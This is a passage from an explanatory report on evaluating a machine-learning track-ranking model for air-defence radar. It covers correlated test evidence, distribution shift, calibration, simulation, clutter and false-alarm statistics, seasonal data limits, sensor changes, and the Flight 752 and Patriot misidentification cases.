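Tracks recorded on the same day are not independent, because they share the weather, the birds, the airline timetable and the state of the radar. If the model handles one flock of gulls correctly on a calm morning, it will probably do the same for the next, so the second flock adds little evidence.

Medical and educational researchers have the same difficulty when they sample many patients from one clinic or many students from one class. They correct for it with the design effect, D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. A ρ of 0 means observations in the same group are no more alike than observations from different groups, and a ρ of 1 means every member of a group gives the same result. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values of ρ in practice lie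 between 0 and 0.20.

Suppose the coastal site collects its 30,000 tracks over 100 days, at 300 a day, with a within-day correlation of 0.1. Then D = 1 + 299 × 0.1 = 30.9, so the tracks are equivalent to 30,000 / 30.9 ≈ 970 independent ones. If the test finds no errors, it supports an error rate below about one in 320, rather than one in 10,000.

Recording more tracks on the same days would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.1, a day's tracks can never provide more information than ten independent tracks, however many the radar records. At 300 tracks a day, the site would need about 3,090 days, or more than eight years, to collect the equivalent of 30,000 independent tracks.

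The figure of 970 is approximate because the design effect describes how grouping widens the uncertainty of an average, and it fits a test with no failures only loosely. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and a test without failures can't show whether failures cluster. Testers could estimate the correlation from more common events, such as moderately high scores on friendly tracks, but false hostiles might cluster more strongly.

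*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives a real example of grouped data from civil aviation. It describes a model that finds runways in camera images. The final test set had 3,488 real images, but they came from only nine flights. If any image from a landing was in the test set, the developers kept all images from that landing out of the training set, so that the model wasn't tested on scenes it had already learned. Images from the same flight are still not independent of each other, however. With the same assumed correlation of 0.1 within a flight, the test set would provide about as much evidence as 88 independent images.

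Dependence between tests can weaken the evidence more than the design effect suggests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which x is the probability that any given test fails and λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure. When λ equals x, the tests are independent. If x is one in 10,000 but λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, with long clean stretches between them. Testers would then need about 300,000 clean trials, instead of the 30,000 they would need if the tests were independent. If λ is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test. With x still at one in 10,000, it would have a 99.99% chance of passing them all, whether the testers ran ten trials or ten million.

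There are good physical reasons to expect failures to come in runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives examples such as a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after road conditions change suddenly, and an aircraft whose control systems come under growing stress in bad weather. Similarly, a radar site that encounters unfamiliar clutter could produce dozens of false hostiles in an hour after months without one.

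Salako and Zhao also calculate the lowest confidence consistent with the stated beliefs of an assessor who sees a 5% probability that failures cluster. This is a worst case rather than the most likely one. Tests without failures raise this confidence at first, but after enough of them it falls towards zero. This is because an assessor would expect a very long run without failures from an excellent system, but also from an unreliable one whose tests were all easy or whose testers failed to notice errors. After a certain point, testers therefore gain more by checking that the tests are varied and the answers correctly marked than by running more of the same tests.

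### Distribution shift and the meaning of a score

All these calculations assume that the test tracks resemble the tracks the model will rank in service. When they do not, what developers can do about it depends on how they differ. Here x stands for a track's inputs, such as speed, height and IFF reply, and y for its class, hostile or not. P(x) is how often each set of inputs occurs, P(y) is how common each class is, and P(y | x) is the probability that a track with inputs x belongs to class y.

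In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. The migrating geese at the coastal site are an example. A slow, wavering track is still almost certainly a bird, but the model was trained on few such tracks and may score them badly.

In label shift, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes while the pattern of inputs within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. At the start of a war, for example, hostile drones might go from one track in 4,000 to one in 100, though each drone looks the same on radar as before. The correct score for any given track then rises, and developers can calculate by how much if they know the new frequency.

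Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and classes, P(y | x). For example, a friendly squadron might start flying low and fast with its broadcasts switched off, so that a pattern that once pointed to an attack now often belongs to a friendly aircraft. An opponent can also cause such a change on purpose. Unlabelled recordings may reveal that the inputs have changed, but somebody has to find out what the objects were to detect concept shift.

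Changes in class frequencies matter even before a model enters service, because developers often train on artificially balanced data. A model trained on the raw Iraq traffic could be right more than 99.9% of the time by calling everything friendly, so developers might give it equal numbers of hostile and friendly examples. If that model scores a track 0.9, the odds that the track is hostile are 9 to 1 in the balanced data, so tracks like it are nine times as common among hostile objects as among friendly ones.

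In traffic with one hostile track for about every 4,000 friendly ones, a balanced score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 × 1/4,000, or a probability of about 0.2%. The score would have to reach 0.99975 for the track to be as likely hostile as friendly. An operator who reads 0.9 as a 90% chance that the track is hostile would overestimate the probability by a factor of about 400.

This correction lowers every score but keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the ranking if the system ranks by score alone. It can change the ranking if the system combines the score with something else. Suppose track A scores 0.9, track B scores 0.5, and B could do three times as much damage. Multiplying score by damage gives A 0.9 and B 1.5, so B ranks first. After the correction, A is about nine times as likely as B to be hostile, so the expected damage from A is about three times that from B, and A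 should rank first.

### Calibration and results by condition

A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. For example, 20% of the tracks it scores at 0.2 should be hostile. Engineers check this by grouping tracks with similar scores and counting the hostile ones in each group. With nine hostile objects among 41,000 sorties, most groups would contain none, and the check would provide little evidence about the high scores, which matter most. The correction for rarity can restore calibration without many new hostile tracks, but only if the tracks in each class still look as they did in training.

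A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in particular conditions. For example, half the tracks scored at 0.2 might come from clear weather and half from fog. If 35% of the clear-weather tracks are hostile but only 5% of those in fog, the average is 20% and the model passes the check, even though its score is too low in clear weather and too high in fog.

Testers can guard against this by reporting the error rate for each condition separately, then weighting it by how often the condition occurs: p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where p is the overall error rate, w₁ is the share of tracks from the first condition, p₁ is the error rate in that condition, and so on. Suppose the coastal site's false-hostile rate is one in 100,000 in calm weather and one in 1,000 in storms. If 10% of the test tracks come from storms, the overall rate is about one in 9,200. In a month when 40% of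 tracks come from storms, it is about one in 2,500, even though the model hasn't changed.

This kind of reweighting works for a new mix of tested conditions, but it can't supply an error rate for an untested one. Dividing the trials among more conditions also leaves less evidence for each. If testers split 30,000 independent, error-free trials equally among ten conditions, the 3,000 trials for each condition support only a claim that its error rate is below one in 1,000.

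Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this approach into a method for keeping safety evidence up to date. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and count a component's successes and failures in each. Every situation starts with the equivalent of one success and one failure, so that a handful of observations can't imply certainty. The method reports an expected success rate and an uncertainty value that shrinks as evidence accumulates. It calculates an overall figure by weighting the situations by how often they occur. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides the observation between the possibilities. For example, if the component fails when rain is 80% likely, the method adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather.

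Their main test used a civil image detector and the 10,000 validation pictures of a public driving data set. The results for detecting people include these:

| Condition | People detected | People missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
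| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure looks precise but hides a much lower rate in fog at dawn or dusk. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate situations, they got the same overall rate of 65.3%, because the mix of situations was the same, but about 21 times as much uncertainty. Even if fog at dawn or dusk became much more common and made up 10% of all encounters, the overall rate would fall only to about 61%, while the detector would miss three in four people in the fog.

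The foggy result rests on just 22 people, some of whom may have appeared in the same picture, so the evidence may be weaker than 22 independent cases would provide. The researchers conclude that such a result would justify restricting use in those conditions or collecting more data there. The data set held only one example of a truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple success rate would be 0%, but the method gives 33% with very high uncertainty. That figure comes mostly from the starting assumption, so a safety case shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

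Herd and colleagues also simulated 5,000 cycles with known failure rates in eight situations, and the method recovered those rates, which confirms that the calculations work when their assumptions hold. When the researchers deliberately filed clear-day results under fog at dawn, the estimate for fog at dawn rose. That situation had so little data of its own that even a small number of misfiled results visibly changed the estimate.

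The method treats the failure rate within each situation as fixed and gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so its stated confidence can stay high after performance has declined. It also can't account for situations that nobody has defined. Adding categories to cover more of them quickly becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, most of which would have little data. The experiment is also limited as evidence for a ranking model, because it measured missed people one at a time and did not measure false alarms or whether one object pushed another off a list.

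### What simulation adds

Simulation can supply the hostile tracks that real traffic lacks. Developers can simulate 299 different drones flying towards the coastal site, repeat each flight in rain and fog, and add gulls until the drone drops off the operator's list. They can also change one condition at a time, which is rarely possible in real weather, and stage attacks too dangerous to fly.

Durand and colleagues show how to search for failures efficiently. Their runway detector was allowed to fail in at most one approach in 10,000. An algorithm chose combinations of distance and approach angle to simulate, then used the results to estimate where the detector would start to fail and to choose the next tests. After 33 rounds, it estimated the failure probability at 58 in 10,000, well above the limit. The researchers stopped the search early to illustrate what a developer could do next, such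 as allowing the detector to operate only within two nautical miles of the runway.

A search like this deliberately picks out difficult cases, so its raw failure count would exaggerate the risk in service. Durand and colleagues therefore weight rare cases by how likely they are in operation. Suppose the coastal site simulates 1,000 tracks in storms, which supply 1% of real tracks, and 1,000 in calm weather, which supplies the other 99%. If the model wrongly flags ten tracks in the storms and none in the calm, the weighted estimate is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But 1,000 calm-weather trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about three in 1,000 for those conditions. Because most real tracks occur in calm weather, the testers could claim with confidence only that the overall rate is below about three in 1,000. They would need many more calm-weather trials to support a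 lower figure.

More runs can't correct an error in the simulator. If it makes every gull fly too smoothly, a million simulated gulls will all share that mistake, much like the tests in Salako and Zhao's extreme case. The problem is worse when developers train and test a model in the same simulator, because the model can learn to rely on the unrealistic smoothness. For example, Bhutia and colleagues' target classifier was 88% accurate on their simulated data, which is only indirect evidence of how it would perform on a real radar.

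Developers need to compare simulated results with real ones before using them to support a claim about performance in service. Durand and colleagues call for flight tests to validate the simulator, and suggest flying some of the points that the search algorithm selected. At the coastal site, the developers could fly a real drone along 20 routes, simulate the same routes in the same weather, and compare the model's scores. The model may depend on details that people do not notice, so it would not be enough for the simulated radar pictures to look realistic. If the real drone averaged 0.6 and the simulated one 0.8, the simulation would understate how often the model misses threats.

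The comparison should include friendly traffic as well as drones, and cases near the alarm threshold, where a small difference changes the result. Even close agreement supports the simulator only in conditions similar to those of the real flights. For example, twenty flights with one type of drone on calm summer days would provide little evidence of how well the simulator reproduces winter storms or a type of drone that no one has yet recorded.

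## How do clutter and the seasons change what the model sees?

The ranking model at the coastal site receives tracks rather than raw echoes, so clutter (unwanted echoes) affects it only through those tracks. Clutter can start a track where there is no object, hide a real object so that it never gets a track, or give a real track the wrong speed or heading. How often this happens depends on the place, the weather and the time of year.

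### Where the echoes come from

Land returns strong echoes, but most come from things that stand still, so a radar can filter them out by discarding echoes with almost no Doppler shift. The same filter can discard a hovering drone, or one flying across the radar's line of sight, because neither is getting nearer or farther away. Cars and swaying trees get through the filter. Leaves, snow and wet ground also change the echoes over the year.

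Terrain also affects radar performance. *Revolutionizing the Abilities of Adaptive Radar With AI* (Kingery, 2024) describes 100 simulated landscapes that Duke University engineers built to test airborne radar. The Bonneville Salt Flats were the easiest and Mount Rainier the hardest. In earlier work by the same group, an AI system tailored to one location was up to seven times better at locating objects than classical methods. The engineers had not tested their methods in the field, and a gain from tailoring a system to one location gives little assurance about its performance in another.

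Waves move, so sea echoes have a Doppler shift and can get past a filter for stationary objects. These echoes grow stronger as the wind rises, and on many coasts they are worst in the stormy months. Rain drifts with the wind, so it can get past the filter too, and heavy rain weakens the signal from anything behind it. A new wind farm changes the radar picture permanently, and the tips of its turbine blades can move as fast as a light aircraft.

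Unusual propagation can make distant objects look close. When warm, dry air lies over a cooler sea, it can bend radar waves downwards so that they follow the surface far beyond the normal horizon. If the site's radar sends a pulse every millisecond, an echo from 150 kilometres away returns just as the next pulse leaves. An echo from a ferry 170 kilometres away arrives after that pulse, so the radar places the ferry at 20 kilometres, where the drone would first appear. These conditions are most common in calm, warm weather, so a site's false distances can be worst in a different season from its sea clutter.

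The US weather radar network picks up migrating birds in spring and autumn, and insects in the warm months. *Detecting and Tracking Communal Bird Roosts in Weather Radar Data* (Cheng, Gabriel and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector trained to find swallows leaving their night-time roosts, which appear on radar as an expanding ring shortly before sunrise. In autumn and winter the ring almost certainly means Tree Swallows, because no other swallow species is then present in North America. The ring is weaker evidence of Tree Swallows in other months.

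Their early detector often mistook rain and wind farms for roosts, partly because the training data contained few examples of either. The researchers corrected this outside the model, using a second radar measurement that separates rain from animals and a database of turbine locations. In the final system, 93.5% of the 521 highest-scoring tracks were roosts, though this figure doesn't show how many roosts the system missed. The coastal site could also use a list of turbines, if somebody updated it whenever a new turbine was built.

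### How doubled clutter power becomes a thousand times as many false tracks

A radar divides the area it covers into cells by distance, direction and often Doppler shift. It declares a detection when the power in a cell exceeds a threshold T. Clutter in a cell is usually the sum of many small echoes, such as those from ripples or raindrops, which sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes cancel out. The total power then follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, so the probability that clutter alone exceeds the threshold is P = e^(−T/μ).

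For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold T must satisfy e^(−T/μ) = 0.01, which gives T = μ ln 100, or about 4.6 times the mean μ. If the mean doubles and the threshold stays the same, the false-alarm rate becomes e^(−T/2μ), which is the square root of 0.01, so it rises from 1% to 10%.

Stricter thresholds are more sensitive to a change in the mean. Doubling the mean raises a rate of one in a million to one in a thousand.

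The effect also grows between detection and tracking. One direction with 96 distance cells and 16 Doppler cells has 1,536 cells in all. If clutter causes false detections in 1% of them, there are about 15 per scan, and at 10% there are about 154. If the tracking program starts a track after three successive detections in the same cell, the probability of a false track in each cell rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. Over three scans, the expected number of false tracks in that direction rises from about 0.0015 to 1.5. This assumes that clutter varies independently from scan to scan. Sea echoes can persist for several scans, which would produce more false tracks.

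The model then scores each false track. Sea echoes appear at low height and often move towards the shore, as the drone does, so a model that relies on height and heading may rank them highly. A few dozen such tracks could fill the operator's list.

Clutter can also change the drone's own score. At 50 metres per second and four seconds between scans, the drone moves 200 metres per scan. If the tracking program adds a wave echo 100 metres ahead of the drone's true position to the drone's track, and calculates speed from the last two positions, it gets 75 metres per second. The estimated time to the site drops from 400 seconds to 267. An echo 100 metres behind gives a speed of 25 metres per second and a time of 800 seconds. Real tracking programs smooth their estimates over several scans, which makes the error smaller but spreads it over a longer time.

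### Thresholds that follow the clutter

Most radars use constant-false-alarm-rate processing, which estimates the clutter around each cell and adjusts the detection threshold to match. A common version averages the power in neighbouring cells and multiplies the average by a fixed number. With 16 neighbours and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, that number is about 5.3. It would be 4.6 if the true mean were known, but an average of 16 readings can be too low by chance, so the threshold needs a margin.

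When clutter doubles everywhere, the threshold doubles too, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 1% but means the radar detects fewer real objects. If the drone's echo has on average ten times the original clutter power and fluctuates in the same exponential way, the probability of detecting it on one scan falls from 62% to 42%, and the probability of three detections in a row falls from 24% to 7%. In rough weather the model may therefore receive the drone's track late or not at all, even though the radar's false-alarm rate looks normal.

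The method assumes that the neighbouring cells resemble the one under test, which is not true at the shoreline. Suppose eight of the 16 neighbours lie over water and eight over land, where clutter is ten times as strong. For a cell just on the land side, the weak sea echoes lower the threshold, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 8%. For a cell just on the water side, the land echoes raise the threshold, and the probability of detecting the drone falls from 62% to about 9%. The edge of a rain shower has the same effect, but its position changes as the shower moves. A designer can use only the stronger half of the neighbours, which reduces false alarms at edges but misses more drones, or only the weaker half, which does the reverse.

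Spiky sea clutter causes a different problem, because a breaking wave can return a strong echo from one cell while the cells around it return weak ones. The detector then can't predict the spike from the neighbouring cells. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders* (Rouzoumka, Terreaux and colleagues, 2025) simulates this by multiplying the ordinary fluctuating power by a second random factor that differs from cell to cell. With the paper's settings, a threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate gives nearly 4%, although the mean power hasn't changed. A threshold meant to give one false alarm in a million gives about one in 470. More elaborate classical detectors allow for spikes, but according to the paper they can fail to hold the false-alarm rate at its intended level when the receiver's electronic noise is added to the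 clutter.

### Learned models of clutter

The same French research group has tried to learn clutter from examples instead of describing it with a formula. They use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. They train it only on echoes without targets, so it learns to rebuild clutter well. It should rebuild an echo that contains a target less accurately, and the size of the error serves as the detection score.

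The first study used only simulated data. It trained and validated the network on 15,000 clutter samples, then measured the network's errors on another 5,000 samples without targets and set the detection threshold so that 1% of these errors, or about 50, exceeded it. In spiky clutter with electronic noise, the network detected weaker targets than the classical methods that estimate clutter from neighbouring cells did. Without the noise, it did worse than the better classical detectors on weak echoes.

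Detection was harder in real sea clutter, which *Latent-Space Metrics for Complex-Valued VAE Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Radar Clutter* (Rouzoumka, Terreaux and colleagues, 2025) tested with recordings from the South African coast. Averaged over the non-zero Doppler cells, reconstruction error gave the best results, narrowly ahead of a classical detector. In the zero-Doppler cell, where a drone that hovers or crosses the line of sight would appear, reconstruction error did much worse and the classical detector led.

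In *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods. They first rescaled each echo using the clutter around it, then merged the network's score with the classical detector's. At zero Doppler, the combination needed about 1 to 2 decibels less signal than the classical detector in one recording (21% to 37% less power) and 0.5 to 1 decibels less in the other. Without the rescaling, merging the scores gave little benefit and sometimes made detection slightly worse. Each recording covered only 1,440 metres of sea, so the gains may not hold on another coast.

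The false-alarm rate is reliable only for clutter like that in the calibration set. The threshold is the level that 99% of the calibration errors fell below. If the 5,000 samples are independent, the false-alarm rate for that clutter is between about 0.7% and 1.3%. If autumn brings steeper waves that the network rebuilds badly, more than 1% of clutter echoes will exceed the same threshold, and nothing in the calibration limits how many more. Rescaling helps when all the clutter in an area gets stronger together, but helps less when the clutter becomes spikier. Rouzoumka and colleagues suggest adapting the calibration to slowly changing backgrounds as a possible extension. A harder test of the present method would be to set the threshold on one recording and count false alarms on the other.

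A 1% rate is also far too high for an air-defence radar that examines thousands of cells per scan. Setting a threshold for one false alarm in a million directly from data would require several million clutter samples, from rough days as well as calm ones.

The network flags any echo that differs from the clutter it learned, whether the echo comes from a drone, a flock of gulls or the first hail of the year. Its score measures how unusual an echo is and gives no evidence that the object is hostile. If developers feed that score into the ranking model as a sign of threat, unfamiliar weather could raise the rank of harmless tracks.

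### Telling drones from birds

Once an object has a track, a classifier can look for signs that it is a drone. The best sign is the motion of its rotors, which can spin several thousand times a minute and add a regular pattern of small Doppler shifts around the main echo. Birds' wings beat far more slowly and give a different pattern. However, Ahmad and colleagues report that a rotor echo can be 15 to 20 decibels weaker than the echo from the drone's body (30 to 100 times less power). The rotor echo fades quickly with distance, and plastic blades or blade guards weaken it further. Rotating parts in roof fans and air-conditioning units can also produce echoes similar to those from rotors.

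Radar can measure speed, height and the shape of the path at longer range, but birds and drones overlap on all three. A longer track can help tell them apart, since a drone may fly straight between planned points while a bird swoops. But that pattern takes time to appear, and the radar may lose the track first. So when clutter rises, the most distinctive evidence is likely to disappear early, leaving the classifier with features that drones share with many birds.

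Ahmad and colleagues tested a learned classifier on real recordings from 25 drone flights at several sites, covering about four hours and more than 55,000 tracks. It was 97% accurate but still raised 3.4 false alarms an hour. Some buyers ask for no more than one false alarm a day, which they consider unachievable in practice with radar alone. The classifier took 9.15 seconds on average to recognise a drone. In that time, the drone approaching the coastal site would cover about 460 metres. If clutter breaks the track and the tracking program starts a new one, that delay can begin again.

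They calculated the results for each recording before averaging, so that a bad hour or site would remain visible. They also suggest using known migration times, for example by requiring stronger evidence before calling a track a drone when large flocks are about. This would reduce false alarms from geese, but it would also make a real drone harder to recognise during migration, and an error in the calendar would make the classifier worse.

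### Tests on scenes the model has not met

Developers often test a model on a randomly held-out share of their data, which can overstate how well it will perform in new surroundings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, used an airborne radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place, from bare soil to a city. When they split the images at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, their best network named the vehicle correctly 96.4% of the time. When they trained it on the two simple scenes and tested it on the city, factory and woodland, it scored 19.5%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

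A developer who relied on the random split would also have rejected the network that did best on the new scenes. That network scored only 89.1% on the random split, but its 33.6% on the new scenes was the highest of all those tested.

Part of the drop could come from having less training data, because the scene test left 19,584 training images instead of 68,091. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) largely removes this objection by training a network on the simple scenes and testing it on both the simple scenes and the new ones. The paper then repeats the test with parts of each image blacked out, retraining the network each time.

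| Part of the image shown | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and its close surroundings | 94.7% | 30.8% |

When the vehicle was removed from images of the training scenes, the network still identified it three times out of four from the surrounding ground. In new scenes the background caused errors, and removing most of it raised accuracy by eight points, a small part of the 74-point loss. Liu and colleagues point to trees and buildings that block the radar or add their own echoes, which change how the vehicle appears. The vehicle-only images were also still about two-thirds background, because Shaya kept a square 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle fitted in a box 45 pixels wide.

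The 96.8% is slightly inflated, because Shaya also used those images to choose which version of the network to keep. Moving from open ground to cluttered places is also a hard test, and the experiment didn't directly test seasons or aircraft tracks, so a ranking model would not necessarily lose 74 points at a new site. But the experiment is good evidence that a model can score highly on a random split and fail almost completely elsewhere, even when the objects are the same.

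### Why one year of data contains only one winter

At 300 tracks a day, the coastal site collects about 110,000 in a year, but all its winter tracks come from the same winter, with one set of storms and one pattern of bird movements. The data can show how much tracks differ within that winter, but not how much one winter differs from the next.

Testers can apply the zero-failure calculation from the previous section by treating each winter as a single trial. A winter is bad if the model misses its performance target during it. After n good winters and no bad ones, testers can be 95% confident only that the share of bad winters is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is 95% after one good winter, 45% after five, and 26% after ten.

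A weather radar archive near the coastal site, similar to the US archive that goes back to the early 1990s, could show whether the recorded winter was unusually calm or had unusually few birds, but not how the site's own radar and ranking model would have performed in other winters. Recordings from other sites add variety, but sites on the same coast share much of the same weather.

If developers randomly split a year of the site's tracks into training and test sets, tracks from every storm and every large flock end up in both. The model trains on some of the geese that flew over on a December morning, and the developers test it on the rest. This estimates how well the model would rank other tracks from days already in its training data. To estimate how well it would rank tracks in unfamiliar conditions, the developers have to train it on spring, summer and autumn and test it on winter.

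In an invented example, the model might score 3% of harmless tracks above the drone when tested on the random split. With 59 harmless tracks present, about two would rank above the drone, making it third on the list of ten. If the figure were 20% on the held-out winter, about twelve would rank above the drone, and it would be off the list.

The second figure may understate the performance of the model that enters service, because the developers would normally train that model on all four seasons. They need a second winter of recordings to find out how a model trained on one winter performs in another. If the model is meant for several sites, they also need to test it on a site whose data they held out entirely from training, because a second winter at the first site gives no evidence about a different shoreline.

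The developers will probably fly the test drones that provide hostile examples in summer, when the weather is good, but record harmless traffic all year. Winter clutter would then appear in the training data only with harmless tracks, and the model could learn to treat winter conditions as a sign that a track is harmless.

Shaya found a similar effect with viewing angles. He trained a network on images of most vehicle types from two angles, but left out a few types at the second angle. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network recognised only 9.0% of the images of the missing types from the second angle, compared with 22.4% when its training included no vehicles from that angle. It labelled 89.5% of those images as types it had been trained on at that angle. At the coastal site, adding a winter of harmless tracks to the training data could likewise make the model worse at recognising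 a winter drone. The developers would need to fly drones in winter too, using some days for training and keeping whole other days for the test.

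## What happens when a force changes its own sensors?

A force changes its ranking model's inputs whenever it adjusts, upgrades, moves or loses a sensor. A sensor's configuration is its hardware, software, waveform (the form and timing of the pulses it transmits), scan pattern, location and alignment at a given time. Any of these can change while the same aircraft, ships and gulls stay in view, and the model then receives different numbers for the same objects. At the coastal site, the changes could include these:

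| Change | Example | Effect on the tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | The radar cuts its bandwidth from 10 to 2 megahertz | Objects 50 metres apart in distance merge |
| Scan rate | The radar scans every second instead of every four | Speeds calculated from successive positions get noisier |
| Software version | The tracking program starts a track after two detections instead of three | False tracks from clutter multiply |
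| New sensor | A second, slightly misaligned radar joins the first | Some objects appear twice |
| Lost sensor | The receiver for civil position broadcasts fails | Every airliner appears silent |
| Relocation | The radar moves 500 metres inland | Shoreline clutter appears at different distances and bearings |
| Misalignment | The radar's north reference is one degree out | Every track moves sideways, by about 350 metres at 20 kilometres |

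Bandwidth is the range of frequencies in a pulse. A radar can separate two objects by distance only if they are at least c/2B apart, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. That is 15 metres at 10 megahertz and 75 metres at 2 megahertz, so after the change, the radar could merge a drone flying 50 metres behind a gull into the gull's track.

Some of these changes would count as improvements. Starting a track after two detections instead of three lets the system track the drone four seconds sooner. But if clutter causes a false detection in 1% of cells, the chance of a false track in a given cell rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. The people who upgrade the tracking program may notice only the faster start, while the ranking model has to rank the extra false tracks.

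A lost sensor affects many tracks at once. If the site normally receives broadcasts from 20 civil aircraft and the receiver fails, all 20 lose the evidence that kept their scores down, and they could fill all ten of the operator's places. The error is worse if the software uses the same value for "receiver not working" and "aircraft not broadcasting", because the model can't distinguish a fault at the site from a silent aircraft.

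### Faster scans and small alignment errors

Suppose the tracking program calculates speed by dividing the distance between an object's last two positions by the time between them. Each position has a typical error of 50 metres along the direction of flight, independent of the previous position's error. The two errors combine to √(50² + 50²) ≈ 71 metres. The typical speed error is therefore 71/4, or about 18 metres per second, when scans are four seconds apart, and about 71 metres per second when they are one second apart.

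The drone, flying at 50 metres per second, is just under seven minutes away. At the slower scan rate, typical errors make it seem about five to ten minutes away. At the faster rate, it could seem less than three minutes away or seem to be leaving, and a gull flying at 12 metres per second could appear to be flying at 83.

The faster radar provides more information, but the formula doesn't use it. If the program fitted a straight line through the five positions from four seconds of one-second scans, the speed error would be about 16 metres per second, slightly lower than before. Even that improvement could cause errors in a model that had learned to recognise gulls by their jittery speeds, since steadier tracks might make gulls look more like drones.

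The position error caused by misalignment grows with distance. An alignment error of one degree (about 0.0175 radians) displaces a track by about 870 metres at 50 kilometres. If the fusion program merges a radar track with a civil broadcast only when their positions agree to within 500 metres, this error will prevent the merge for any airliner more than about 29 kilometres away. The airliner then appears as two tracks, one with a broadcast and one without. The track without a broadcast looks like an unidentified object flying fast towards the coast, which is the sort of track the model should rank highly.

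### The alignment error in the Flight 752 shootdown

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after takeoff from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq used by US forces, and it expected retaliation. The unit was an SA-15, a vehicle that carries a radar and missiles. It is not known to have used machine learning.

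According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020), the crew moved the unit and then aligned it incorrectly with north, which shifted its bearings by 107 degrees. The airliner approached from the south-east, on a bearing of 143 degrees, but the operator's display showed it at 250 degrees, so it seemed to be coming from roughly the direction of Iraq.

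The Iranian report lists three further failures. The operator's message about the target did not reach the coordination centre, he classified the airliner as a threat, and he fired without the permission that procedures required. He launched the first missile about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft and the second 30 seconds later. Iran's final report, published in March 2021, gave the alignment error as 105 degrees.

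Fox and Van Themsche (2021) called this explanation plausible in *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, but said Iran had given no evidence for it. Fox chaired the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, and Van Themsche directed its air investigations. They objected that Iran had not explained how the misalignment arose, what the crew did to check the calibration, or how experienced the operator was.

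In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a separate team of Canadian officials considered a misalignment likely but concluded that it should not have led to a shootdown by itself. Nine flights had left the airport earlier that day, four of them after the time Iran gave for the unit's move. Those four would probably also have appeared to come from the wrong direction, so the unit's immediate commanders had several chances to notice the error.

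*Operator Action #1*, a section of the Canadian report, casts doubt on Iran's account of the move. Iran said the unit moved only 100 metres, but such systems do not normally need realignment after so short a move. Iran also said the unit stayed on standby until five minutes before the airliner took off, which the Canadian team found hard to believe at a time of high alert. *Operator Action #2* notes that the misalignment should not have changed the airliner's apparent speed or climb, so these could have helped the operator tell it from an incoming cruise missile. The team could not establish how precisely the unit displayed height.

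The Canadian analysis is also limited, because the team relied partly on classified intelligence that outsiders can't check, had no access to the unit's recorders, and worked for a government that was seeking reparations from Iran. But both governments consider the misalignment real or likely and disagree mainly about how it arose and who should have caught it.

A ranking model could not reliably detect such an error from one track. Rotating the whole radar picture changes every bearing and course by the same amount but does not change speed, height or distance from the radar. Each value could still fall within the range in the training data, so a check for unusual values might miss the error.

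Comparing the radar with an outside reference works better. Flight 752 was broadcasting its position, and according to the Iranian report the signals came through properly, though it isn't clear that the missile unit could receive them. The coastal site could compare the radar bearing of every airliner with the bearing calculated from its broadcast. If single comparisons have a typical random error of 0.3 degrees, the average over ten airliners has an error of about 0.1 degrees, so a one-degree misalignment would be detectable. An error of 105 degrees would be detectable from the first airliner.

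### Postol's hypothesis about neighbouring radars

A radar's tracks can also change because of somebody else's equipment. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hypothesizes that this happened to Patriot in Iraq in 2003.

In Postol's account, two Patriot radars of the same type, in the same mode, illuminate one aircraft. The first radar receives the echo of its own pulse, then an echo of the second radar's pulse a moment later. It treats the late echo as its own and registers a second, more distant object. A radar signal travels 30 kilometres in 0.1 milliseconds, so a delay of that length would place the false object 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft, since the radar halves the distance to allow for the trip out and back.

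The false object lies on the same line of sight as the aircraft, so it also appears higher. If the aircraft is 20 kilometres away and 9 kilometres up, the false object appears 35 kilometres away and nearly 16 kilometres up. In Postol's example, its height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

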